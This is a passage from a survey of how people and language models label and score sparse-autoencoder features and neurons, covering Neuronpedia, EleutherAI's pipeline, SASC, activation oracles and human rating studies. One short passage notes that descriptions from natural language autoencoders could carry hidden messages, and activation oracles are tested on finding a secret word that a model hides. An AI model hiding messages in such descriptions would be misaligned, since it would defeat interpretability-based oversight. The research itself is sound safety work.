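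Lin and Bloom (2024) explain in *Announcing Neuronpedia* that an SAE splits even a small model into a very large number of features, and that researchers need to generate, store and search a page of examples for each one. This engineering work can slow research or prevent it. They wanted to solve this problem with Neuronpedia, which had produced pages for over 600,000 features by the time of the announcement.

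Neuronpedia was also short of money, though Lin doesn't give this as a reason for the change. He wrote on Manifund that all earlier funding had run out by February 9, 2024, and that he was paying for the site himself. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and similar causes, then funded the new version for a year.

Players would have struggled to label every feature in any case. Bloom's SAEs alone had about 294,000 features, some 29 times the number of labels that Lin credits to players. The game had run for about half a year, and at that pace players would have needed well over a decade to label each feature once. Scoring one label per feature at $0.24 each would have cost about $70,000.

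So the end of the game isn't evidence that models had caught up with people. The new site's labels came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4 that players had competed against, and Lin and Bloom admitted the labels were "not currently amazing". They considered imperfect labels useful for navigating hundreds of thousands of features. They also warned that top-activating examples can be misleading and gave researchers a way to test a feature on new text, which they called crucial for validating an interpretation. Checking was still left to people, but now to researchers interested in a particular feature rather than players working through a queue.

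Volunteers could still write labels around the time of the change. In a comment to Bloom, Lin wrote that anyone could submit a label for one of the new SAE features and have it scored. His own label for a feature about Star Wars got 96 out of 100.

### Labeling on the site in 2026

As of October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page lists tools for searching for and inspecting features, using them to change a model's behavior, and tracing a model's computation in circuit diagrams, but no labeling game. The site's *Privacy* page still describes its purpose as letting users "contribute useful data", but models now write nearly all the labels. Neuronpedia held over 50 million labels by March 2025, so the 10,000 or so from players would make up about one in 5,000.

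Neuronpedia still shows some of the volunteers' labels, marked as uploaded by a user, beside newer ones from GPT-4 Turbo. The neurons in this table are from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, and the last row is an SAE feature from the same layer.

| Page | Volunteers' labels | GPT-4 Turbo's label |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, neuron 1 | the words "Age", "one" and "a" | words related to having or providing information |
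| Neuronpedia, neuron 1000 | reviews of science fiction or fantasy, especially the word "favorite" | ratings, evaluations and comparisons |
| Neuronpedia, neuron 1924 | commented on or negatively affected by | confusion, surprise and not understanding |
| Neuronpedia, neuron 2405 | "and or in"; also "sentences about negative news" | numbers and their context, such as ages and counts |
| Neuronpedia, feature 6871 | phrases like "they appear", "they seem" and "it was" | the word "as" in comparisons |

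The volunteers often name particular words where GPT-4 Turbo names a theme, as the early player advised. In the last row, however, both labels name words. Two volunteers disagree completely about neuron 2405. The neuron pages show no scores for any of these labels, so a reader would have to test the neurons on new texts to find out which labels are right.

People can also have a model write a label by choosing a labeling method and a model, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, on each unit's page. The site records who made the request. One user had GPT-5 label a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, and got a description of basketball statistics and repeated numerals. GPT-4 Turbo had labeled the same neuron as personal names or locations. On another page, a bot requested the label. Requesting a label takes none of the judgment that players needed in the game, though people can also add comments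 and collect features in lists.

The automated methods have changed too. The older method, based on OpenAI's, focused on the tokens where a feature is most active. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that fires just before the number 8. With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled it "citation numbers". The new method also gives the model lists of the tokens that come next and the tokens that the feature makes more likely, and it produced the label "say 8". Lin notes that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts because it often relies on lists of tokens without their full context. A labeler that sees the whole text might do better on such features, but he had not yet found an example.

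Neuronpedia's *fall update* reports that in late 2025 the site replaced many of its labels for Google's Gemma 2 models, using a more general prompt designed for models that reason before they answer. Automation on this scale can let obvious failures through. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a page about a prompt of this kind, lists recent labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The prompt asks for 3 to 20 words, but one label consists of hundreds of words of the model's reasoning, which breaks off before it reaches an answer. A human reader or a simple word count would catch this error, but a short, plausible label that is wrong is harder to detect.

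An experimental method labels features without example texts. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models from Anthropic. One model turns activations into text, and the other turns the text back into activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave the first model an SAE feature's direction and sometimes got a reasonable label. This is cheaper than using a frontier model, and it avoids arbitrary choices about which examples to show and how to word the prompt. They warn that their test was unscientific and that they don't know why the method works.

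Lin and Chanin also use the autoencoder to score existing labels. In the versions that work acceptably, the first model describes the feature, and the score measures how similar in meaning that description is to the label. A high score means that two models described the feature similarly, but both descriptions could contain the same mistake. The method doesn't check the label against new activations, which the game's scorer did to a limited extent.

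In the same post, Lin and Chanin invite outside contributors to help with work other than labeling. They ask for reliable, hard-to-game tests of the new autoencoders, for newly trained autoencoders, and for proper experiments on why the labeling works. They want contributors to use AI as "a copilot, not the director", rather than paste the task into a chatbot and send back the result.

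## Language-model labels for sparse-autoencoder features

In July 2024, EleutherAI released an open pipeline in which a language model writes the labels and scores them. A fuller account, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The team found that human labels scored about as well as model labels, but the human sample was small and language models did the scoring.

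### Which examples the explainer sees

The pipeline runs ten million tokens of web text through a model and records where each feature fires. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 percent of the features per layer never fired in the sample, so a labeler has no examples of them to work from. For each of the others, the explainer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, gets 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. Markers surround the active tokens, and a list of their activations follows each snippet.

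OpenAI had shown GPT-4 only the examples with the strongest activations. The EleutherAI team compared this with drawing examples at random from all the texts on which the feature fires, and with drawing equally from each tenth of its activations, ranked from weakest to strongest.

A feature's label can depend on which examples the explainer sees. One feature's strongest examples were about buffers, and from these the explainer wrote a label about things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. A scoring model classified 93 percent of test texts correctly with a label that covered these, compared with 74 percent with the narrower label. But a wider sample can also make a pattern harder to find. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 89 percent. A random sample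 led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Across more than 500 features, the choice of examples made little difference on average. The median score was 74 percent with the wider samples and 72 percent with the strongest examples.

The instructions to reason step by step, as a person would, made labeling much slower and did not noticeably improve the scores, so the main experiments left them out.

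### A label that is too broad and one that is too narrow

EleutherAI uses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to show how a label can fail. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every case in which the feature fires, but low precision because it also covers "bus stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision because the feature fires in every case it covers, but low recall because it misses "won't stop".

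Suppose a test has twelve texts: two with "don't stop", two with "won't stop", four with a plain "stop" and four without the word. Suppose also that a scorer applies each label correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on active texts and its accuracy on inactive texts. In the last column, four random texts without the word replace the four with a plain "stop".

| Label | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy, random inactive texts |
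|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pipeline uses random texts that don't activate the feature, and with these the broad label looks as good as the exact one. When the team instead used texts that activate similar features, balanced accuracy fell from over 80 percent to about chance. Some of those texts may have activated the original feature too, so the drop may overstate how imprecise the labels were.

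### Detection, fuzzing, embedding and intervention

In simulation scoring, OpenAI's method, a model predicts a feature's activation on every token. The EleutherAI team argues that whether an SAE feature fires matters more than how strongly, since it is inactive on nearly all text. Most of the team's scores therefore measure how well a label distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

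In detection, the scorer reads the label and five texts at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each text. For each feature, the main tests used 100 texts that activated it (ten from each tenth of the activations) and 100 that did not. Detection does not test whether the scorer can identify which word activated the feature.

Fuzzing checks whether a label fits the specific words on which a feature fires. The scorer sees texts with certain words marked, some correctly and some not, and decides whether every marked word fits the label. If the label is about positions in American football, the scorer should accept "tight end" and reject "about". Comparing a label's fuzzing and detection scores can show what is wrong with it. The label "verbs that link a subject to additional information" got 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It describes the active words well, but such verbs occur in almost any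 text, so it doesn't help pick out the texts on which the feature fires.

Embedding scoring uses a small model to convert the label and each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so it doesn't need a chat model's judgment. The score is the probability that a random text that activates the feature is closer to the label than a random text that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. This method takes the least compute, but it works poorly for labels about grammar, because a sentence containing "plus" isn't similar in meaning to a description of conjunctions. A fifth method, surprisal scoring, measures how much a label helps a model predict the text.

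Intervention scoring tests what a feature does to the model's output. A program boosts the feature while the model writes a few tokens, and a second model estimates how likely the label is as a description of the result:

score = average log p(label | text with the feature boosted) − average log p(label | ordinary text).

If boosting the feature raises the label's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. The team compares features only at equal strengths of intervention, since a strong enough intervention makes a model repeat itself, which would make any feature easy to describe. One feature in Gemma makes the model write words about reputation, though the texts on which it fires have no simple description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have higher intervention scores. So a feature whose examples show no pattern may be better described by its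 effect on what the model writes next.

### The comparison with human labels

For the 2024 release, Gonçalo Paulo, one of the developers, labeled 35 features of a GPT-2 SAE by hand, and the models labeled 350. The team then labeled 100 features by hand for *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The table gives the median scores from the later comparison.

| Labeler | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
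|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Random label | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

The human labels tie with those of the two larger models on fuzzing and detection. They score higher on simulation, where the median human label beat at least three quarters of Claude's. The paper's summary that model and human labels are similar therefore fits the fuzzing and detection scores better than the simulation scores. People may have described more exactly where a feature fires and how strongly, but that would probably have given them a lead on fuzzing too. The sample of 100 features makes it hard to conclude more.

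"Similar" here means similar scores. The team did not report whether the human and model labels had the same meaning. Two labels can fail in opposite ways and still get the same score, as with the broad and narrow labels for "stop", which both scored 0.75. A person could therefore have corrected many of the model's mistakes while making as many new ones.

Paulo helped build the pipeline and knew what its scores reward, so his results are weak evidence of how well crowdworkers or volunteers would do. But EleutherAI warns that people don't always write labels to maximize fuzzing and detection scores, and that the labels people find good may need a different measure. A short label that helps a researcher find a feature may score lower because it leaves out the feature's rarer uses.

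To check how well the scores match human judgment, the team had people rate 81 labels against 700 texts in total, with at least five per label. The four rating options ranged from "not related to the text" to a label that describes the activation of the tokens. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. Fuzzing and detection scores therefore predict human ratings reasonably well, though they will often put two labels of similar quality in the wrong order. Embedding scores predict them poorly, so the small human lead on that measure is weak evidence that the human labels are better.

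If the raters saw only texts on which the feature fires, their ratings measured only recall. High agreement between these ratings and a score may then be partly because neither penalizes labels that are too broad.

### What the pipeline costs

EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with $200,000 for earlier methods. A person who spent two minutes on each feature would need 50,000 hours.

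Most of the saving comes from scoring. Simulation used about 24,000 input tokens to check a label on five texts, while detection or fuzzing used under 800. The published token counts and prices suggest that the totals include only one such check per feature, which is very little testing. At the prices in the 2025 paper, detection and fuzzing on 100 texts per feature would cost about $19,000 for 1.5 million features with Llama, still far less than simulation.

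### SASC's win over human labels

Model labels won more clearly in an earlier study. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, introduced a method called SASC ("Summarize and Score") and applied it to 1,500 "transformer factors", directions in BERT that an earlier team had found with a technique related to SAEs.

SASC takes the 50 three-word phrases that activate a factor most, shows GPT-3 a random 30 of them, and asks for a common theme. It collects five candidate labels this way. GPT-3 then writes ten sentences related to each candidate and ten unrelated ones, and SASC runs them through BERT. Each candidate's score is the factor's average response to the related sentences minus its average response to the unrelated ones, measured in standard deviations. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

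The human labels came from Yun and colleagues, who described 31 of the factors in 2021. SASC's labels scored higher than the human labels on 19 of the 31 factors (61 percent), with an average score of 1.6 against 1.0.

This lead is fragile. A fair coin would come up heads 19 or more times in 31 tosses about one time in seven. The difference in averages depends on two factors for which SASC scored 11.19 and 9.83. Without them, the human average is 1.1 and SASC's is 1.0. SASC also had five tries per factor, while the human labelers had one. An equally good labeler with five independent tries would win 83 percent of the time, according to the formula for repeated attempts on Neuronpedia. SASC's five candidates were probably similar, which reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

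The scoring may also have favored machine wording, because GPT-3 wrote the test sentences from the labels. The prompt asked for phrases "similar to the concept of" the label, which suits a topic such as SASC's "names of parks", but many of the human labels describe grammar or layout. "Past tense" scored −0.77 and "Close Parentheses" scored −0.08, perhaps because GPT-3 wrote about these things instead of using them. Yun and colleagues had also written in shorthand, such as "park. Noun. a common first and last name", and had no reason to make it clear to GPT-3.

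One of the two extreme scores may be an example of this. The human label for the factor, "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)", scored −0.83, while SASC's label, "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology", scored 9.83. SASC's label itself contains a list of nouns. If GPT-3 imitated it and wrote more lists, the factor would have responded strongly because the human label was right. One would have to read the test sentences to be sure.

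But the wording sometimes favored the human label. For one factor, the human label "left. Verb. leaving, exiting." scored 4.44 and SASC's "leaving or being left" scored 0.90, although they mean nearly the same thing. These scores differ by more than three standard deviations, so the measure is too sensitive to phrasing to show which labeler is better.

Singh and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They built 54 artificial units, each designed to respond more strongly to text closer in meaning to a chosen phrase, such as "sports news". SASC recovered the phrase 88 percent of the time. This fell to 75 percent without the scoring step, 67 percent when the example phrases came from an unrelated collection of text, and 68 percent when the researchers added noise to the units' responses.

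A keyword search compared each label with the known answer, and a person corrected the search's mistakes, so the result here did not depend on GPT-3's own grading. The search was fairly generous, accepting any mention of grammar for both the unit that responds to grammatical text and the one that responds to ungrammatical text. The units were also designed to have a single clear theme, which many real units lack. No people labeled the same 54 units, so the 88 percent figure has no human baseline. Singh and colleagues suggest that where the language model is too weak for the task, users should treat SASC's labels as candidates for a person to check.

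### Explainers that read a feature's vector

SASC and the EleutherAI pipeline both depend on finding good examples. More recent explainers avoid this by taking a network's internal numbers directly as input. For an SAE feature, the input is its vector, the direction d that the feature contributes to the sum. No published work appears to compare these explainers' labels with human ones.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add the vector to a language model's own activations, h, while the model reads a fixed prompt that ends in "The target concept is:". They rescale it to suit the size of those activations:

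new h = h + 0.2 × (average length of h) × (d ÷ length of d).

The layers above that point then turn the altered activations into a short label. Without training, the model almost never produces a suitable label, so Meng and colleagues trained those layers on up to 48,000 pairs of features and Neuronpedia labels. The trained model can label new features without example texts.

To test it, they had another language model judge whether each new label agreed with the label on Neuronpedia. The best version's labels agreed for 56 percent of 1,000 features whose Neuronpedia labels had passed the strictest quality filter. Models write nearly all of Neuronpedia's labels, so the test mostly compared model-written labels with each other. The judge also accepted labels broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's, so both faulty labels for "stop" would pass.

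People contributed mainly by checking the training data. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, they saw no coherent pattern in the examples that activated the feature most strongly. Of the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only about one label in nine correctly described a real pattern. They therefore had a language model filter the labels before training, then inspected 50 of the remaining feature-label pairs and found them generally sound.

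In a few selected cases, SAEVerbalizer's labels are more literal than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that fires on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's is "forever". Volunteers on Neuronpedia often improved GPT-4's labels by making them more literal too. But SAEVerbalizer learned from labels that models had inferred from examples, so it can still inherit errors in those labels.

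In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach. They trained language models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations, such as whether a text is positive in tone or what a model's hidden instructions are. In one test, the oracle had to find a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. It succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. They compared the oracles with other automated tools, not with human labelers. They also tried training on SAE feature labels, but left this out because the results were mixed. The oracles often guess wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence.

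*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may answer questions by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations, which makes it hard to test whether it extracts anything beyond the input. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a name. The oracles for open models answered about 14 percent of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent without the training, so they extract some information that isn't in the text.

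Natural language autoencoders, the paired models that Lin and Chanin tried on SAE features, need no labels for their main training objective. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pair with reinforcement learning, rewarding a close match between the original activation and the one rebuilt from the description. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations and, by the researchers' own measures, became more informative during training.

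However, the reward is for reconstruction, so the descriptions could carry hidden messages, the same worry that OpenAI's contractors helped to address. Researchers could test the descriptions with people here too, by asking them to predict which new texts will activate a feature and comparing their accuracy with that of people using human labels.

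## People rating sparse-autoencoder features

EleutherAI scored labels, but in other studies people have rated the units themselves, usually to compare SAE features with neurons or one kind of SAE with another. Raters found the features much clearer than neurons. These ratings are weaker evidence that people can label features correctly, because a rater can find a feature clear and still misread it.

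### Anthropic's 14-point rubric

When Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons in 2023, they trusted no metric more than human judgment. Adam Jermyn, who did the blind rating, had written the rubric with his colleague Nick Turner. For each unit, he formed an interpretation from the tokens on which it fired and the tokens that it made more likely to come next. He then gave points as follows:

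| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens on which the unit fires | 0–5 |
| Fit with the tokens it makes more likely | 0–3 |
| Bonus if the tokens that don't fit have clearly smaller effects | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a perfect fit with the likelier tokens rules out the bonus.

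The team divided each unit's activations into 11 equal ranges between zero and the maximum, and Jermyn scored ranges separately to avoid relying on top-activating examples. His 412 scores cover 162 features and neurons, or two to three ranges per unit. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he typically could not form any hypothesis about a neuron. The team considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. Jermyn's interpretations fitted strong activations better than weak ones.

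The comparison left out 460 of the SAE's 4,096 features, which never fired or fired on fewer than one example in a million. The team's impression was that almost none of the very rare features made sense, so the median describes only the other 89 percent. Only one person did the rating, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would have agreed with him. He didn't know which units were features and which were neurons, but he was so familiar with both that he may sometimes have guessed.

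Automated scores also favored features. Claude wrote a label for each unit and used it to predict 540 activations, and its predictions correlated better with the real values for features than for neurons. When Claude used the labels to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, it was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Claude's scores and Jermyn's ratings therefore both favored features as a group, but they may have differed on which features are clear. A model would have to judge individual features correctly to replace a human rater.

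### Ratings of features in circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people rate units in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They studied circuits for two tasks. A circuit is the set of units that most affect how a model does a task, together with the connections between them. In the first task, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with a distant subject, such as "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". In the second, a classifier built on the model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse.

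Each rater saw a page listing the tokens on which a unit fired most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the unit off. Example texts appeared below these lists, with darker blue marking stronger activations. The rater wrote a description of the unit and rated, from 0 to 100, how interpretable it was and how complex its meaning was. The table gives the average interpretability ratings.

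| Units | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| The 30 with the most effect on verb agreement | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| The 30 with the most effect on the biography task | 81.5 | 36.0 |

Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, an AI-safety training program. They describe the channel's members as machine-learning researchers and expect that a random sample of people would have varied more. In describing the ratings, they don't report how many raters there were or how much the raters disagreed.

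Raters scored the features with the most effect on a task higher than random features, by 29 points for the biographies, but the difference was small for neurons. The higher ratings may have more to do with what the features respond to than with their place in a circuit. Many features in the biography circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which a rater can recognize from a few highlighted words. The verb-agreement circuit depends on grammar, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and its features got lower ratings.

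### Topics instead of grammar

Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often mistakenly named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns.

A label can fit every example a rater sees and still be wrong. Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns, and the examples shown happen to come from the news: "senators rejected the bill", "voters want change" and "new taxes on fuel". The label "politics" fits all three, but the feature would also fire on "carrots" in a recipe and would not fire on "the senator resigned".

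In the verb-agreement circuit, such a label would hide the feature's function. The model has to detect whether the subject is plural to select between "do" and "does". If a diagram of the circuit labeled that feature "politics", readers couldn't tell from it how the model selects the verb.

The raters made this error even though they knew about machine learning. Untrained labelers have no obvious reason to do better, and they may do worse if it doesn't occur to them that a model could use a feature for plural nouns. Marks and colleagues didn't test this. They attribute the error partly to their study design and suggest trying other instructions. One could, for example, ask labelers what the highlighted words have in common grammatically before they read the rest of the text.

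Language models make similar mistakes. GPT-3.5, for example, labeled the neuron for the word "to" with a financial topic. If topics distract both people and models, a person reviewing a model's label may be misled by the same topic and approve it. Neuronpedia's volunteers often avoided vague themes by naming exact words, but that wouldn't be enough here, because the label "the words 'senators' and 'taxes'" also leaves out that both words are plural.

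### Comparing two kinds of autoencoder

Researchers also use ratings to check that a new SAE design hasn't made features harder to understand. Standard training penalizes large activations, so the SAE learns to underestimate them. The gated SAEs in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) avoid this by determining whether a feature is active separately from estimating how active it is. They need about half as many active features as standard SAEs to reconstruct a model's activations equally well.

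Five people rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated 192 from Google's Gemma 7B. They didn't know which kind of SAE or which layer a feature came from. For each feature, the rater decided whether its behavior had an explanation, especially on its strongest examples, wrote the explanation down, and said whether the feature was interpretable ("yes", "maybe" or "no").

When these answers were scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated features averaged 0.13 higher than standard ones, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. If gated features were no clearer, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded only that gated features are at least comparable to standard ones.

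Variation in how strict the raters were could have hidden such a small difference. A lenient rater's "yes" may be a strict rater's "maybe", a gap of one point, which is almost eight times the measured difference. Every rater therefore judged equal numbers of gated and standard features, and the analysis compared features that had the same rater and came from the same part of the same model. This removes the effect of strictness from the comparison, but each feature had only one rater, so the study can't show how often two people would agree about a feature.

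Raters looked mainly at the strongest examples, which may have hidden a difference between gated and standard SAEs. Standard SAEs tend to have many faint activations, which the gated design cuts off with a threshold. It is unclear whether this makes features easier to interpret. Jermyn's method of scoring each activation range separately would have tested this better.

The analysis also used only the raters' verdicts. A "yes" with a wrong explanation counted as much as a "yes" with a correct one.

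### People doing the language model's task

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, had people label features and then use their own labels to predict where the features would fire. C2R is a training method that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several features. In the automated version of the test, a language model reads 15 texts that activate a feature and writes a label of up to 30 words. GPT-5-mini then uses the label to pick which of 15 new texts should activate the feature.

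Three paid annotators from a university, with high-school-level English, each labeled the same 30 features and made 450 predictions about them.

| Annotator | Predictions matching GPT-5-mini's | Disagreements | Correlation with GPT-5-mini's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |

The last column shows the correlation between the annotator's and the model's scores across features. These correlations are weaker than the match rates, partly because each feature's score depends on only 15 predictions, so one disagreement changes it by almost 7 percentage points.

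Jin and colleagues cite these results to justify using GPT-5-mini in place of human judges. They report how often the annotators agreed with the model, but not how often the annotators were right. When a person and the model give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so with average agreement of 97.3 percent, their accuracy on this test can differ by at most 2.7 percentage points.

People and the model must also have made many of the same mistakes. In the main tests, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92 percent of the time for the two kinds of SAE in the human study. If it was also wrong 8 percent of the time on these 30 features, the annotators avoided at most 2.7 percentage points of error, or about a third of the model's mistakes, and shared at least 5.3. Some of the shared errors may come from the features themselves, since a feature affected by absorption fails to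 fire where even a good label predicts that it will. In other cases, people and the model may have misread the examples in the same way.

The test may also have been too easy to separate good labelers from mediocre ones. In the example that Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round shapes. Several of the 15 texts contain "circular" or "round", and most of the others have nothing to do with shapes. Only one seems meant to mislead, by mentioning the "eleventh round" of a racing series.

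### Clear features with wrong labels

A clarity rating records whether someone found an interpretation that seems to fit the evidence shown. Anthropic's rubric is stricter than a yes-or-no rating, but a wrong interpretation can still score well on it. Suppose a rater decides that the plural-noun feature is about politics and gives 3 points for confidence, 4 for fit with the active tokens and 2 for specificity. The rater gives no points for the tokens that the feature makes more likely, such as "are" and "were", because they have nothing to do with politics. The total is 9, which is still above the level that Bricken and colleagues considered quite interpretable.

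Seeing which tokens a feature makes more likely should lead a careful rater to reconsider a topic label. However, the raters in the circuits study also had evidence of each unit's effect on the output, and they still often named topics.

Meng and colleagues inspected Neuronpedia labels and found that about half of the features with a coherent pattern had an inaccurate label. Models generated almost all of those labels, so this is not an error rate for people, but it shows that a clear feature can easily have a wrong label.

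Marks and colleagues tested their interpretations of features by using them to try to stop a classifier from relying on gender. The classifier had learned to predict profession from biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so it could do well in training by detecting gender. They inspected the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and switched those off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women from each profession, where a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels only about half the time.

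| Units switched off | Correct profession | Output matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features chosen by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |

Human judgment matched an automatic selection that had access to the gender labels, and did better on the worst group, which is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled least well. Marks and colleagues gave up on the same exercise with neurons because they could interpret essentially none of them.

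These results are better evidence of accuracy than a clarity rating is, since systematic misreadings would have left the classifier dependent on gender or damaged its ability to recognize professions. But the researchers only had to decide whether each feature was relevant to recognizing professions. One feature responds to female-related words in women's biographies and makes words like "husband" and "née" more likely. A researcher who mislabeled it "female names" would still have switched it off.

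## Mechanical Turk workers testing labels beyond the strongest examples

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test directly whether labels are accurate, which clarity ratings don't measure. The workers judged which pictures fit each of 1,000 labels that automated methods had produced for neurons in image-recognition networks. A method that picks concepts from a list scored highest, ahead of two methods in which a language model writes the label. No person wrote any of the labels, so the study is evidence about how people check labels, not how they write them.

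The final version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) estimates that workers make mistakes about 23 percent of the time, up from 13 percent in the earlier version. It also estimates smaller savings from the new methods.

### What the workers did

Each task showed a worker one label and 15 pictures, and the worker selected the pictures that contained the labeled concept. A program then calculated the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations, which the worker never saw. Earlier crowdsourced studies had mostly asked whether a label fits the strongest examples, which measures only recall.

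The pictures came from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs with known contents. Each task paid the worker 5 cents, plus a 1-cent fee to Mechanical Turk, and took about 15 seconds, or one second per picture. Only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 percent could take part.

One judgment cost $0.004, so three judgments on each of the 50,000 pictures would cost $600 per label. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that testing a few thousand neurons this way would cost up to about $1 million. A cheaper test has to use a sample of the pictures, which makes individual workers' mistakes matter more.

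### Choosing which pictures to show

A random sample is inefficient because most labels describe something rare. Suppose the label is "mountain goats" and 1 percent of the pictures show a mountain goat. A random sample of 180 pictures will include about two with goats, which is too few to show how the neuron responds to them.

The score depends heavily on those few pictures. To compute a correlation, we take each picture's activation and the concept's presence (1 or 0), measure how far each is from its mean in standard deviations, multiply the two distances, and average the products over all pictures. Suppose 1 percent of the pictures contain a goat, and the neuron fires equally on all of them and on nothing else. The product is then 99 for each picture with a goat and 0.01 for each picture without one, so the goat pictures contribute 99 percent of the total.

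Oikarinen and colleagues therefore show workers more of the pictures that are likely to have large products. In theory, the best plan is to draw each picture with a probability proportional to the size of its product. This requires knowing in advance which pictures contain the concept, so they use estimates from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They call the method model-guided importance sampling. The probability of drawing picture x is

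q(x) = 0.8 × s(x) + 0.2 ÷ (number of pictures),

where s(x) is proportional to the estimated size of the product and adds up to 1 over all pictures. The second term gives every picture some chance of selection, even if SigLIP has misjudged it.

If SigLIP recognizes every goat in the example, about 143 of the 180 pictures will contain one. Without a correction, this sample would make goats seem extremely common. The calculation therefore multiplies each picture's contribution by its probability in a random draw and divides by q(x). A goat picture then counts about one eightieth as much as it would in a random sample, and each of the others counts almost five times as much. The correction keeps the sampling from favoring one label over another, and the extra goats make the estimate more precise.

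In the final version, guided sampling needs about 13 times fewer pictures than random sampling for the same accuracy. The estimate in the 2025 version was around 30 times fewer. The reduction depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. The next table comes from a simulation without worker errors, with 180 pictures for each of 2,048 neurons. SigLIP's accuracy is the chance that it scores a picture containing the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

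| SigLIP's accuracy on the concept | Neurons | Average error, random sampling | Average error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

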